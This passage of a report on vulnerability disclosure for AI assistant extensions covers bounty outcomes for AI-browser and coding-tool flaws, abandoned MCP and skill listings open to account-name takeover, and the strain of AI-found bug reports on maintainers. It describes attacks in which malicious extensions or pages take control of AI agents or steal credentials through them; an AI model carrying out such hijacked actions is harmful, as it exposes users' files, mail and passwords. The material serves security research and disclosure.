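| Gemini in Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | $7,000 | CVE-2026-0628, severity 8.8 out of 10 |
| Perplexity Comet | Read local files and browsing history, take screenshots, control the agent | $7,000 | None |
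| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | $5,000 | CVE-2026-55945, severity 4.2 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | $900 | None |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | $600 | None |

All five companies accepted the reports, so the researchers fared better than Rehberger or Tenable. Google fixed Chrome in early January 2026 and Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July, and anyone can look up the fixed version of either browser. The payments are hard to reconcile, because Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic for what the table describes as the same capability, control of the agent, though an agent's powers differ between products.

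Other researchers had less success with Claude in Chrome. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes two earlier vulnerabilities in it. Anthropic fixed one, ShadowPrompt, in version 1.0.41. For the other, ClaudeBleed, it released a partial fix that researchers bypassed within a day. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security warned that a few lines of code could still get Claude to perform tasks involving a user's mail and calendar. *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Manifold had already alerted Anthropic several times.

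ShadowPrompt also shows why excluding other companies' software from a disclosure policy can be awkward. It combined two flaws that were minor on their own. Claude's extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, and one subdomain hosted another company's flawed CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots). Under Anthropic's policy of February 2025, a researcher who had found only the CAPTCHA flaw might well have concluded that Anthropic did not want a report of it.

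Silence may be more common among smaller vendors. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* reports how vendors had responded some weeks after the researchers disclosed an attack on AI browsers. One had patched its product, one had released a patch that failed, one had closed the report without acting, and three had not answered. PointGuard AI sells security controls for AI and has an interest in a bleak picture, but the vendors could easily dispute these counts if they were wrong.

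### Browsers built into coding tools

On 29 October 2026 Forever Security published a second study, on the small browsers that developers and agents use inside coding tools to preview a website while building it. The operators' replies were much worse than those to the first study. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so the study is also advertising, as the German site KIberblick points out in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026). KIberblick nevertheless considered the technical details well documented and checked the tools' release notes for fixes.

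| Tool | Consequence of the flaw | Reported | Reply to Forever | Status on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | A local page could read any file on the computer | 23 July | Declined | Unclear |
| OpenAI Codex | The same | 27 July | None | Open |
| VS Code | The same | 10 September | Declined | Open |
| Cursor | A web page could run code after one key press | 10 September | None | Fixed on 1 October |
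| GitHub Copilot | A web page could display a false address | Not before the fix | Not applicable | Fixed on 13 October |

The file-reading flaw is the most serious one here. A developer downloads a stranger's project, asks the assistant to set it up, and clicks a link the assistant offers. In Forever's test, the page behind the link collected passwords and access keys from all over the disk and sent them away.

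Anthropic and Microsoft both declined this report, citing Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. Their position has some logic, since opening a stranger's project in a programming tool has always been risky, and a developer who says "yes" to the prompt has accepted part of that risk. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, replied that coding assistants are unusable without that permission, so everyone grants it.

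*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Claude Desktop and VS Code already tried to confine a local page to its project folder. The check was incomplete, so the attack exposed everything outside the one folder the developer had agreed to trust. This counts more heavily against the two companies than how people behave, because they would have had no reason to build the check if trusting a project meant trusting it with the whole disk.

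Anthropic refused Forever's report but accepted as valid one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day and that KIberblick describes as equivalent. Neither Forever nor Anthropic has said whether a fix followed. The two reports may have gone to different reviewers, or Noma may have explained the danger better. A reporter who gets a refusal has some grounds for asking again, as Opera's change of mind also suggests.

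The table shows that researchers can infer very little from a company's silence about whether it is working on a problem. Cursor never answered Forever but had a fix ready in three weeks. Microsoft answered but left the flaw open. OpenAI had said nothing to Forever for 94 days when it told The Register, a news site, that it knew of the problem and was working on it. If OpenAI had sent the researchers a two-line message saying so in July, they could have considered it when choosing a publication date.

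Another of Forever's reports concerned Claude Dispatch, which let people send tasks from a phone or web browser to the Claude program on their computer. Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that a malicious browser extension could also send tasks, and so run code on the computer, even if the browser was on a different machine. Anthropic accepted Forever's report of 14 May 2026 and responded that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October.

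Retiring a feature fully fixes the flaw in it, but users had to wait a long time for that. When Weizman published on 4 November, 174 days after the report and a few days past the target date, he described the flaw as exploitable until the retirement. He also wrote that two other Claude features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack by design. In his view, a logged-in web session doesn't prove that the user approved a command. Anthropic could reply that people want these features for remote control. It could keep them and still ask for confirmation on the computer itself, which a browser extension could not click, but this would make them less useful to someone away from their desk.

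### Fixes and bounties without an advisory

Forever's two studies include several flaws that a company accepted, paid for or repaired without giving users a CVE or an advisory. Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic paid for the September findings, but none of the three flaws has a CVE. Cursor fixed its browser without publishing an advisory or saying which version contains the fix.

Vendor habit is a likelier explanation than severity for which flaws get a CVE. Microsoft issued one for a flaw with a severity of 4.2, while Comet, which the researchers considered the worst of the five, has none. Google and Microsoft have published security notices for their browsers for many years, and newer companies may not have set up a process for doing so. A missing CVE can affect many people. Samsung preloads Comet on its Galaxy S26 phones, and Claude in Chrome has passed seven million downloads, according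 to *open sesame*, an article in an AI newsletter.

Companies have reasons to stay quiet. Browsers and coding tools often update themselves, so most users get the fix whether or not they know about it. A detailed notice can also help attackers find people who haven't updated.

Cursor has not said which version is safe, so a user who has postponed updates can't tell whether their copy is vulnerable, but a GitHub Copilot user can check for version 1.1.29 or later. Many employers use software that compares the programs on their staff's computers with lists of known CVEs, and it won't detect a flaw that has no CVE.

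An update also doesn't undo an attack that has already happened. The September attack required a malicious browser extension. Updating Comet may stop that extension from controlling the assistant, but the extension stays installed and can still read and change the web pages the user visits. Only a notice would give people a reason to look for it or to change passwords it might have copied.

A CVE can be published before a fix exists. Seven of the ten products in OX's table had a CVE entry but no patch. This is uncomfortable for the vendor, but anyone running one of these products can look up the entry and take the server off the public internet until a patch is released.

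When a vendor publishes no notice, the public has to rely on the reporter. The Hacker News cautioned that the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever's own account. It also noticed that Forever put its total earnings at about $20,000, while its individual figures add up to $20,500. The difference is trivial, but more important claims, such as which files an attacker could read, also rest on Forever's account. A short advisory from each vendor would let users check those claims against a source other than Forever, a company that sells protection.

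## Unreachable developers in MCP registries and skill marketplaces, 2025 to 2026

Many MCP servers and skills come from individuals whose only public contact is a GitHub account, and some have since deleted that account. Companies such as Perplexity and Anthropic are easy to find, though they may not answer a report. Researchers have counted dead and abandoned listings in several ways since 2025, but fewer have recorded what happened when they tried to report a flaw.

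### Many indexes and no single operator

OpenAI alone operated the 2023 plugin store. It received a manifest with a contact address for every plugin, reviewed it, and could remove the plugin for everyone. No company has that role for MCP servers or skills.

An MCP registry is usually an index whose entries each give a name, a description and a link to code stored elsewhere. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 listings from six registries in June and July 2025. One directory listed 27 registries at the time. Four of the six registries studied were indexes, and 99 per cent of their entries linked to public repositories (shared project folders) on GitHub. The other two, Smithery and npm, store the files themselves.

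The registries did little checking. On mcp.so, one of the larger indexes, nine sample configurations contained GitHub access tokens that developers had apparently pasted in by mistake. Five still worked, and an attacker could have used them to alter the developers' code. Most registries later accepted a test server from OX Security.

Skill marketplaces differ in how they list and store skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. ClawHub reviews skills and stores them itself. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions, but its command-line tool fetches the skill from GitHub. Skills.sh doesn't require a submission. It lists a skill after somebody installs it from GitHub with the marketplace's tool, so the developer may not know about the listing, and Skills.sh may never have been in touch with the developer.

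Copies make it harder to find the right person to contact. About a third of the skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found by searching GitHub directly duplicated ones they already had. A reporter who finds a vulnerability in one copy has to work out which is the original, and fixing the original does not automatically fix the copies. Similar names can also mislead reporters. Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only by an added "mcp" or "mcp-server", and in about four-fifths of these groups the packages had different maintainers.

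The standard place for contact details on GitHub is SECURITY.md, a file that explains how to report a vulnerability. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes reports to the companies and open-source groups behind a set of MCP servers, some of which lacked the file. Skill authors' public profiles also give little contact information. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected profiles for 5,326 authors, of whom 83 per cent were individuals. Only 45 per cent gave a website or blog, and 29 per cent named a company.

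### What the counts measure

Two more studies looked at MCP servers. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected entries from six markets over 14 days. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, gathered addresses from 11 sources and contacted the servers directly. The results look inconsistent because the studies counted different things as failures.

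| Study | Date | What had failed | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2025 | Market entries that were not valid projects | 8,974 of 17,630 | 51% |
| Li and Gao | June–July 2025 | Links from four indexes to server code | 1,379 of 52,539 | 3% |
| Liu and colleagues | December 2025 | Skills whose repositories had gone | 7,353 of 42,447 | 17% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Early 2026 | Listed skills missing from their repositories | 21,800 of about 112,600 | 19% |
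| Padilla | 21–24 July 2026 | Running servers that stopped answering | 193 of 464 | 42% |

Guo and colleagues accepted 8,656 entries as valid after excluding inactive copies of other projects, placeholders, and projects with no executable code. Their figure describes the quality of the listings, not whether developers can be reached. A placeholder's developer might still answer email, though there would be nothing to report, and a valid project's owner may have lost interest months ago. The choice of definition greatly affects the result. At mcp.so, Guo and colleagues rejected 57 per cent of the entries, while Li and Gao found that under 7 per cent of the links were dead.

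Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9 per cent of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year. That would be a better sign of absent developers, but the figure is hard to believe. Anthropic released MCP only in November 2024 and the study dates from 2025, so hardly any server could have been idle that long.

Padilla's count has the least to do with developers. Of the 464 servers that answered on 21 July, 193 did not answer three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary test deployments, restarts by hosting companies, and developers' laptops going offline. In many cases the developer was probably still working on the project. The churn still makes reporting harder, because a server may be gone by the time the developer reads the message, then return at a new address with the same vulnerability. The servers Padilla rated critical lasted somewhat longer, with nine of 41 (22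 per cent) gone. Padilla cautions that a server's disappearance doesn't prove that its vulnerability was fixed.

Most of the 21,800 missing skills were missing because developers had reorganised their repositories and the marketplaces still pointed to the old folders. The owner's account usually still existed, so it might still be possible to contact them. Holzbauer and colleagues found only 188 repositories that had become private or required a login.

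A deleted repository is a worse sign, since the project's contact file and discussion page disappear with it. But platforms and authors also delete malicious skills, so some of the 7,353 counted by Liu and colleagues may be gone because a report succeeded.

Li and Gao came closest to counting vanished developers, because they checked whether the account behind each dead link still existed. It did for 1,167 of the 1,379 links (85 per cent), and a reporter could search those owners' profiles and other projects for a contact address. None of the five counts tested whether developers reply to messages, so they don't show how many are reachable.

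### How an abandoned listing becomes a vulnerability

The remaining 212 dead links pose a separate danger. A GitHub address includes the owner's account name. If the owner deletes the account, GitHub makes the name available again after 90 days, and someone else can register it and create a repository with the same name as the original. The outdated registry entry then leads to the new owner's code under the original developer's name. Renaming an account creates a similar risk, because GitHub redirects the old address to the new one only until someone else claims the old account name and recreates the repository.

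The original developer can do little about this because the old name no longer belongs to them. The registry can correct the entry, and GitHub can refuse to release the name.

mcp.so had 111 of the 212 links, MCP Market had 95, and the other two indexes had six between them. Li and Gao found another 304 links that still worked but depended on forwarding from a name that appeared to be free. In 139 cases the developer had listed the server again under the new name, leaving the old entry in place for users to choose by mistake.

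The figure of 212 is probably an upper limit for dead links. Li and Gao checked that the accounts no longer existed but did not try to register their names, and GitHub does not allow some names to be registered, such as those of recently deleted accounts.

Li and Gao reported their findings to the affected registries and assistants, but they describe the outcome for only two. They wrote to Cursor's security address about a separate flaw that could make Cursor use the wrong extension. Cursor confirmed the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue. Several owners of affected servers had no public contact details, so Li and Gao sent mcp.so the findings and a list of the servers that had leaked credentials, but mcp.so never replied.

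When the researchers collected the data again, they found just one token, which had expired. Either mcp.so had acted without telling them or the owners had noticed the mistake themselves. Their account of the disclosure doesn't cover what happened to the 212 names.

For skills, Holzbauer and colleagues also tested whether GitHub would let a stranger recreate the abandoned repositories that had at least five stars. Seven repositories were open to takeover, and 121 listed skills depended on them. These skills had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032.

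The researchers had to register the account names themselves to run the test, and they kept the names behind vulnerable skills so that attackers could not take them. This protected users without waiting for anyone to reply, but the users' safety now depends on a few academics keeping the accounts. The names also had to be registered by hand, which would be laborious for the hundreds that Li and Gao found.

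Holzbauer and colleagues notified the affected marketplaces and recommended that they store skills themselves, as ClawHub does. They don't report a reply. Stored copies prevent this kind of takeover but preserve any vulnerability in the saved version, though the marketplace can withdraw that version without the developer's help. They also recommended permanently retiring abandoned names, which GitHub could do without finding the developers.

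### How maintainers respond

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide the best figures on replies in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They studied 53 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. Of these, 35 came from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVEs, which they searched in February 2026. The other 18 came from public discussions on the GitHub pages of 100 popular servers.

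| Maintainer's response | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as high priority and addressed | 33 | 62% |
| Treated as low priority and addressed | 8 | 15% |
| Answered but not addressed | 9 | 17% |
| No answer | 3 | 6% |

Maintainers changed their code in 41 of the 53 cases, after an average of 37.3 days, which is within CERT/CC's 45-day deadline. The changes averaged about 200 lines in three files. Four of the 41 left the server exploitable. Vulnerabilities without a fix had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data, so the full exposure must have been longer.

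The fix time can understate how long a maintainer took to act, though, because Shi and colleagues measure it from the first public report. If a maintainer ignores a private email in January, the reporter publishes in March, and a fix appears a week later, the study would record seven days, although the maintainer had known for two months.

The sample probably also understates how often developers fail to respond. An unanswered email leaves no public trace unless the reporter takes another step, such as requesting a CVE or opening a public discussion. On GitHub, the maintainer normally publishes the project's advisory and requests the CVE, so a project with an absent maintainer is less likely to have either. The 18 vulnerabilities from GitHub discussions also came from popular projects, which are more likely to have an active maintainer.

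Even a moderate bias could change this estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that every answered report became public but only one ignored report in ten did. The three silent cases would then represent 30, and the true share of reports without an answer would be 30 out of 80, or 38 per cent, instead of 6. There is also some bias in the other direction, since a maintainer who fixes a problem quickly and privately may leave no record, and reporters who get no answer may be more inclined to go public. But many people who find a flaw in a stranger's hobby project will send one message and do nothing more.

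Public records also cover very little of what researchers find. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) retrieved 119 CVE records from a similar search, also running to February 2026. Removing duplicates, incomplete records and unrelated uses of "MCP" left 24 vulnerabilities, only 11 of them in servers. Shi and colleagues had counted 35 server vulnerabilities, so the result depends heavily on the selection rules. Padilla alone found 68 reportable vulnerabilities by testing 414 servers. Li and Gao's scanner flagged 833 servers, and they confirmed 37 of the 41 results they checked by hand.

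Padilla's experience gives a better idea of what happens to an ordinary report. Many of the developers were individuals with no SECURITY.md file or security contact. Padilla used GitHub's advisory system where possible and otherwise opened a public issue on the project's page. Some developers fixed the problem within 24 hours, others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned the code although the server was still running. Padilla had not yet published response rates because 49 of the 68 advisories were still under a 90-day embargo.

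A public issue will reach anyone who still watches the project, including attackers. Using the issue only to ask for a private contact, without describing the vulnerability, is safer. This delays the report to an active developer by a few days, but it reveals little if the developer is no longer active.

### Reports about skills

The skill studies provide almost no evidence about individual developers, because the researchers reported their findings to the marketplaces. Liu and colleagues flagged 8,126 skills by 2,891 authors, mostly for careless practices, and reported the high-risk ones to the platforms before publishing. The platforms acknowledged the reports, and more than a hundred skills have since disappeared. The share removed by the platforms is unclear because the paper calls 87 skills "high-risk" in one place and rates 1,619 as high severity in another.

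When a skill is malicious, the marketplace is the right place to report it, since warning the author would only help the attacker. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills in an archive of ClawHub (*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). Eight were still available when they published on 5 February 2026. Some resembled skills that other researchers had already reported, and the Snyk team concluded that marketplaces lacked a workable way to act on such reports.

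If a skill is vulnerable but not malicious, its developer may be glad to fix it. If the marketplace removes the skill without passing on the report, the developer may publish it elsewhere with the same mistake. ClawHub would be able to forward reports to developers whom an outside reporter could not reach, because it has a way to contact them. Developers sign in with GitHub accounts, and Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's API exposed the email addresses attached to those accounts. This was a privacy leak, since neither GitHub nor the ClawHub website displayed the addresses by default.

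### When no developer answers

Sometimes another company can limit the damage without the developer's help. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, found working keys for paid AI services in the code of MCP servers. They reported the keys to the affected vendors, several of which promptly cancelled them. Cancelling a key may break the server for its users, but it stops strangers from running up charges on the developer's account.

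An assistant's operator can also protect a vulnerable server. Shi and colleagues built SpellSmith, a tool that adds warnings to the descriptions an assistant reads and makes the model reconsider each request before sending it. In tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the tool cut the attack success rate from 64 per cent to 0.13 per cent. It does not change the server's code, however, so an attacker who can reach the server directly can bypass the assistant and its warnings. An operator would also need to know how often the tool blocks legitimate requests.

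If the vulnerability remains, the reporter can ask the registry to delist the extension. Delisting protects new users quickly if the registry responds, but it doesn't help people who have already installed the extension, and it removes the page where they might have seen a warning. Other registries may still list the extension. Guo and colleagues found that 42 per cent of projects were listed in more than one market and 7 per cent in four or more.

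Delisting also takes away software that people may depend on, so the registry needs good evidence, which automated scanners don't provide. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five agreed on only 33. The researchers also re-examined 2,887 flagged skills together with the projects they belonged to, and only 15 still looked suspicious. They were looking for malice, so some of the others may have had ordinary vulnerabilities. Still, a registry that removed everything a scanner flagged would mostly punish developers who had done nothing malicious.

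A warning on the listing is less drastic. Users can decide for themselves, and a developer who returns can fix the problem and have the warning removed. But few people revisit a listing after installing an extension, and a registry that only counts downloads can't notify them. The assistant could display the warning when it loads the extension, which would reach current users whichever registry they had used. Operators would have to accept warnings from registries they don't control, and somebody would have to check that the warnings are true.

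A coordinator such as CERT/CC can back a report that a registry has ignored. But it has no special way to identify the owner of a deleted account, and it would probably not take on a case about a skill with 25 downloads. The reusable account names are a better case for a coordinator because GitHub and a handful of registries could protect the users of hundreds of listings.

The last option is to publish. CERT/CC's guidance allows this after a period of silence, and Padilla publishes when the 90-day embargo ends, even if the maintainer has not replied. Waiting has little value if the developer has gone for good, unless a registry, an operator or a hosting company uses the time to protect people. Publication lets users disconnect the extension, but those who miss the news are left with a vulnerability that attackers now know about and nobody will fix. Withholding the working attack reduces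 that risk for most vulnerabilities, but not for an abandoned account name, because the name is all an attacker needs. Somebody has to reserve or retire the name before publication.

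## AI-found vulnerabilities and the strain on deadlines and inboxes, 2025 to 2026

Some developers read every report they get and still can't keep up. AI tools have made vulnerabilities much easier to find, even for people with no training. Otto (2026), in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes finding one in six hours with two free AI models and no coding experience. The flaw was in an outside developer's WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 installations. Otto sent it to a third party, which confirmed it 24 hours later.

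The best record of how this affects recipients comes from curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. Although curl is not an assistant extension, a small group maintains it, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the reports they receive.

### From worthless reports to too many good ones

In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that curl had not received a single valid security report made with AI help. The project began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and banned anyone who sent "AI slop", meaning worthless generated text. Stenberg compared the flood of reports to an attack meant to knock a service offline, in a complaint that Willison reproduced. One such report described a crash in a function that did not exist.

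In September 2025, curl was still getting only three or four reports a week, and seven experienced maintainers shared the work, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026.

By October 2026 the complaint was nearly the opposite. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that worthless reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports in a few months, all made with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate but far too long. According to Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October 2026, about ten reports arrived each day during one week that month, roughly 20 times the rate a year earlier.

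Accurate reports can take more work than false ones. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) puts the time for each at hours to days, most of it spent understanding the problem and deciding whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. Fixing a confirmed vulnerability is usually quick.

Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker and kept only high and critical ones private. Anyone can now help assess and fix the less severe flaws, but attackers can also read the reports. Stenberg explains that curl holds back the CVE record until it releases the fix. A one-person extension would gain less from this approach because few outsiders watch its tracker, and a medium-severity flaw in a mail extension might expose a user's mail.

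### A batch of 45

AI companies now send reports as well as receive them. Anthropic runs OSS Scanner, a free service that scans important open-source projects with its models. One of curl's maintainers signed up, and on 5 November 2026 an automated email arrived listing 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which Anthropic rated low.

Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that curl's maintainers confirmed five findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still pending. Stenberg said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

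curl's experience with the security company Aisle was much better. Over about a year, Aisle's engineers used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that received CVEs, and they wrote several dozen changes to curl's code, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since Aisle had searched the code first and curl had since raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. But Aisle's people checked the findings and helped with repairs, which is where curl's maintainers spend their time.

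### How the labs report to others

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities that OpenAI finds in other people's software. A security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it, including reports from automated systems. OpenAI generally follows the recipient's procedure but reserves the right to choose another. It prefers a security email address or GitHub's private reporting, avoids public trackers, and generally does not participate in bug bounties.

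OpenAI sets no fixed date for publication and usually waits for the recipient's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, the recipient cannot be reached, or the recipient has not acted with appropriate diligence.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for reports sent before 1 January 2027. For reports sent from that date, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise. A recipient who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It labels AI findings as such, includes a candidate patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace before sending many findings to one project. The policy covers open-source software, and closed-source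 software only with authorisation, so it would apply to many MCP servers on GitHub but not, by default, to an extension developer's private server.

Both labs keep more freedom as reporters than they give to people who report to them.

| | When the lab reports | When someone reports to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, channel | Email or private GitHub report, generally no bounties | Bugcrowd first, then email |
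| OpenAI, publication | Usually with consent, but possible without it if the recipient fails to act | After a fix or sufficient mitigation, with no time limit |
| Anthropic, publication | After 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | After written confirmation from Anthropic, with no time limit |
| Anthropic, first reply | Outside coordinator after 15 days of silence | Acknowledgement promised within three business days |

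OpenAI at first told Tenable to join its bounty programme, but it generally declines to join other companies' programmes. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it doesn't give the recipients of its own reports the same say. If Anthropic argued that it repairs its own services faster than a volunteer can repair a project, that would be a reason for it to accept a short deadline.

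### Anthropic's overdue reports

Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. In May 2026 it opened a public ledger of findings. Each entry begins as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered the details. A post on Openwall (2026) pointed out that "disclosed" in the ledger means reported to the maintainer. The project's name stays hidden until the disclosure window closes.

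Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, has followed the ledger from the start. In June, he counted ten unpublished findings that were more than 90 days old and 168 that would pass that mark within a month (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026). When VulnCheck checked again in July, Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings, but the ledger still had its original 1,611 entries, 126 of which had become published CVEs. More than 150 entries had passed Anthropic's deadline, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026).

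The gap between the first two figures is less serious than it looks, because many of the findings may not be real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these findings as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The overdue entries are harder to excuse because Anthropic set the deadline itself.

Anthropic updated the figures on 26 August and has done so twice since.

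| | May 2026 | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 18% | 12% |

The share of reports with a patch fell in the autumn because Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports while the number of patches grew by half. Maintainers had also had little time to patch many of the newer reports. They had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71 per cent. The CVEs that Anthropic (2026) lists are mostly in general-purpose software such as LibreOffice and Wireshark, so small extension developers may well reply less often.

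Some of the totals don't agree. After the August update, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed entries in the ledger, while the dashboard above it showed 421. In November Anthropic lowered three totals after finding that many reported findings were duplicates of its own, so some maintainers may have had to read about the same bug twice.

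Anthropic says outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that rate includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. A batch with a high rate can also contain few vulnerabilities. In the curl batch, which had no human review, 41 of the 45 findings (91 per cent) identified a real problem, but only five were vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent most of its reports (3,225 of 5,087) directly to maintainers without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

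On 16 November Anthropic acknowledged the overdue reports. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic said it was giving the maintainers concerned 30 more days and would then publish. It did not say how many reports were overdue and mentioned only those of high and critical severity.

### How long recipients should get

That announcement also introduced the shorter deadlines. Anthropic argues that a 90-day wait made sense when a vulnerability was likely to stay private for months, but when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Models can also help write the fix.

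Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, had announced a similar change three days earlier. It now publishes each vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not there is a fix, and will cut the wait to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, adds a practical reason for a fixed rule: Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

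The two policies differ on how long to wait after a fix before publishing full technical details. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days so that users have time to update. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day wait because attackers can use AI to work out a vulnerability from the patch almost at once. The difference matters more for MCP servers that people install on their own computers than for hosted assistants.

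VulnCheck's figures only partly support this argument. The median time from a CVE's publication to known attacks fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers used within 31 days of publication barely changed, at about 200. Attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities (1.3 per cent), about the same rate as for the rest. Evidence of attacks often appears late, and these figures stop in June, so they provide little evidence about the more capable models released since.

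The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that abruptly shortening the deadline would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. They also expected that staff would fix bugs with deadlines before more serious bugs without them, and that some vendors would stop trying if they could not meet the deadline. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline in stages.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open because the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix properly. This helps developers who are working on a fix, but it puts no pressure on those who aren't. Anthropic is flexible too, promising to negotiate when a fix requires changing a specification, which would include fixing a flaw in MCP itself.

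### Whether a report should include a tested patch

Finding a bug now takes the reporter very little effort, but the recipient still has to spend hours on it. Requiring a tested patch would move some of that work back to the reporter and discourage people who submit whatever a model gives them. To be useful, the patch should come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, without breaking the project's existing tests.

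curl's experience suggests that this would save less time than it seems to. The slow part is deciding whether the problem matters, and the maintainer still has to do that before accepting a stranger's code. The backwards finding in Anthropic's batch shows what can happen if the maintainer skips it.

Many reporters could not meet the requirement for a tested patch. Rehberger had no access to ChatGPT's code when he reported the image leak, and nobody outside a company can patch its hosted server. Prompt injection may not be patchable, which would leave only a choice of restrictions. It seems fair to expect a tested patch from a lab that has the source code and sends findings in bulk, but unwise to reject an individual's report for lacking one.

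### A volunteer and an operator

Suppose a volunteer can spend five hours a week on an MCP server and receives ten reports that each take four hours to assess. Assessment alone would take eight weeks. By a 30-day deadline, the volunteer would have assessed about five reports and fixed nothing. Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace would help if all ten came from Anthropic, but ten unrelated reporters using AI tools won't coordinate with each other. Even under normal conditions, the MCP maintainers who fixed public vulnerabilities took 37 days on average.

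A short reply in the first two weeks is probably the most useful thing this volunteer can do. Under Anthropic's policy, it keeps the report from going to a coordinator for lack of an answer and gives the volunteer a chance to ask for the extra 14 days. The volunteer should also give their own severity rating, because the deadline depends on severity and Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. Moving a finding from high to medium adds 15 days. Among findings where Garrity could compare the two ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and maintainers 51.3 per cent.

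Anthropic's new deadlines exclude findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company did not say which deadline applies to those findings, so this is unclear for volunteers who sign up for OSS Scanner.

An operator with a security team has much less need for 90 days, since it can switch off the affected feature while it works on a proper fix. Silvanovich encourages vendors to prepare such measures because an attacker may find the flaw first. A 30-day deadline might have led OpenAI to restrict the image leak months earlier.

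If the operator hears about the vulnerability before the deadline, it can also protect the volunteer's users by disabling the extension on the day the details come out and restoring it once the volunteer has a fix. Neither lab's outbound policy mentions telling the platform that lists the vulnerable software.

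## Store rules for developers and shared reporting forms, 2025 to 2026

The company that runs an extension store decides what developers must provide to list an extension. In 2023 OpenAI asked plugin developers for an email address and a legal page, and loosely enforced its rules about both. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for more, and Anthropic requires developers to accept vulnerability reports from strangers. Researchers have also built a shared form that could save people who report vulnerabilities from writing to every company separately.

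### What Anthropic asks of developers

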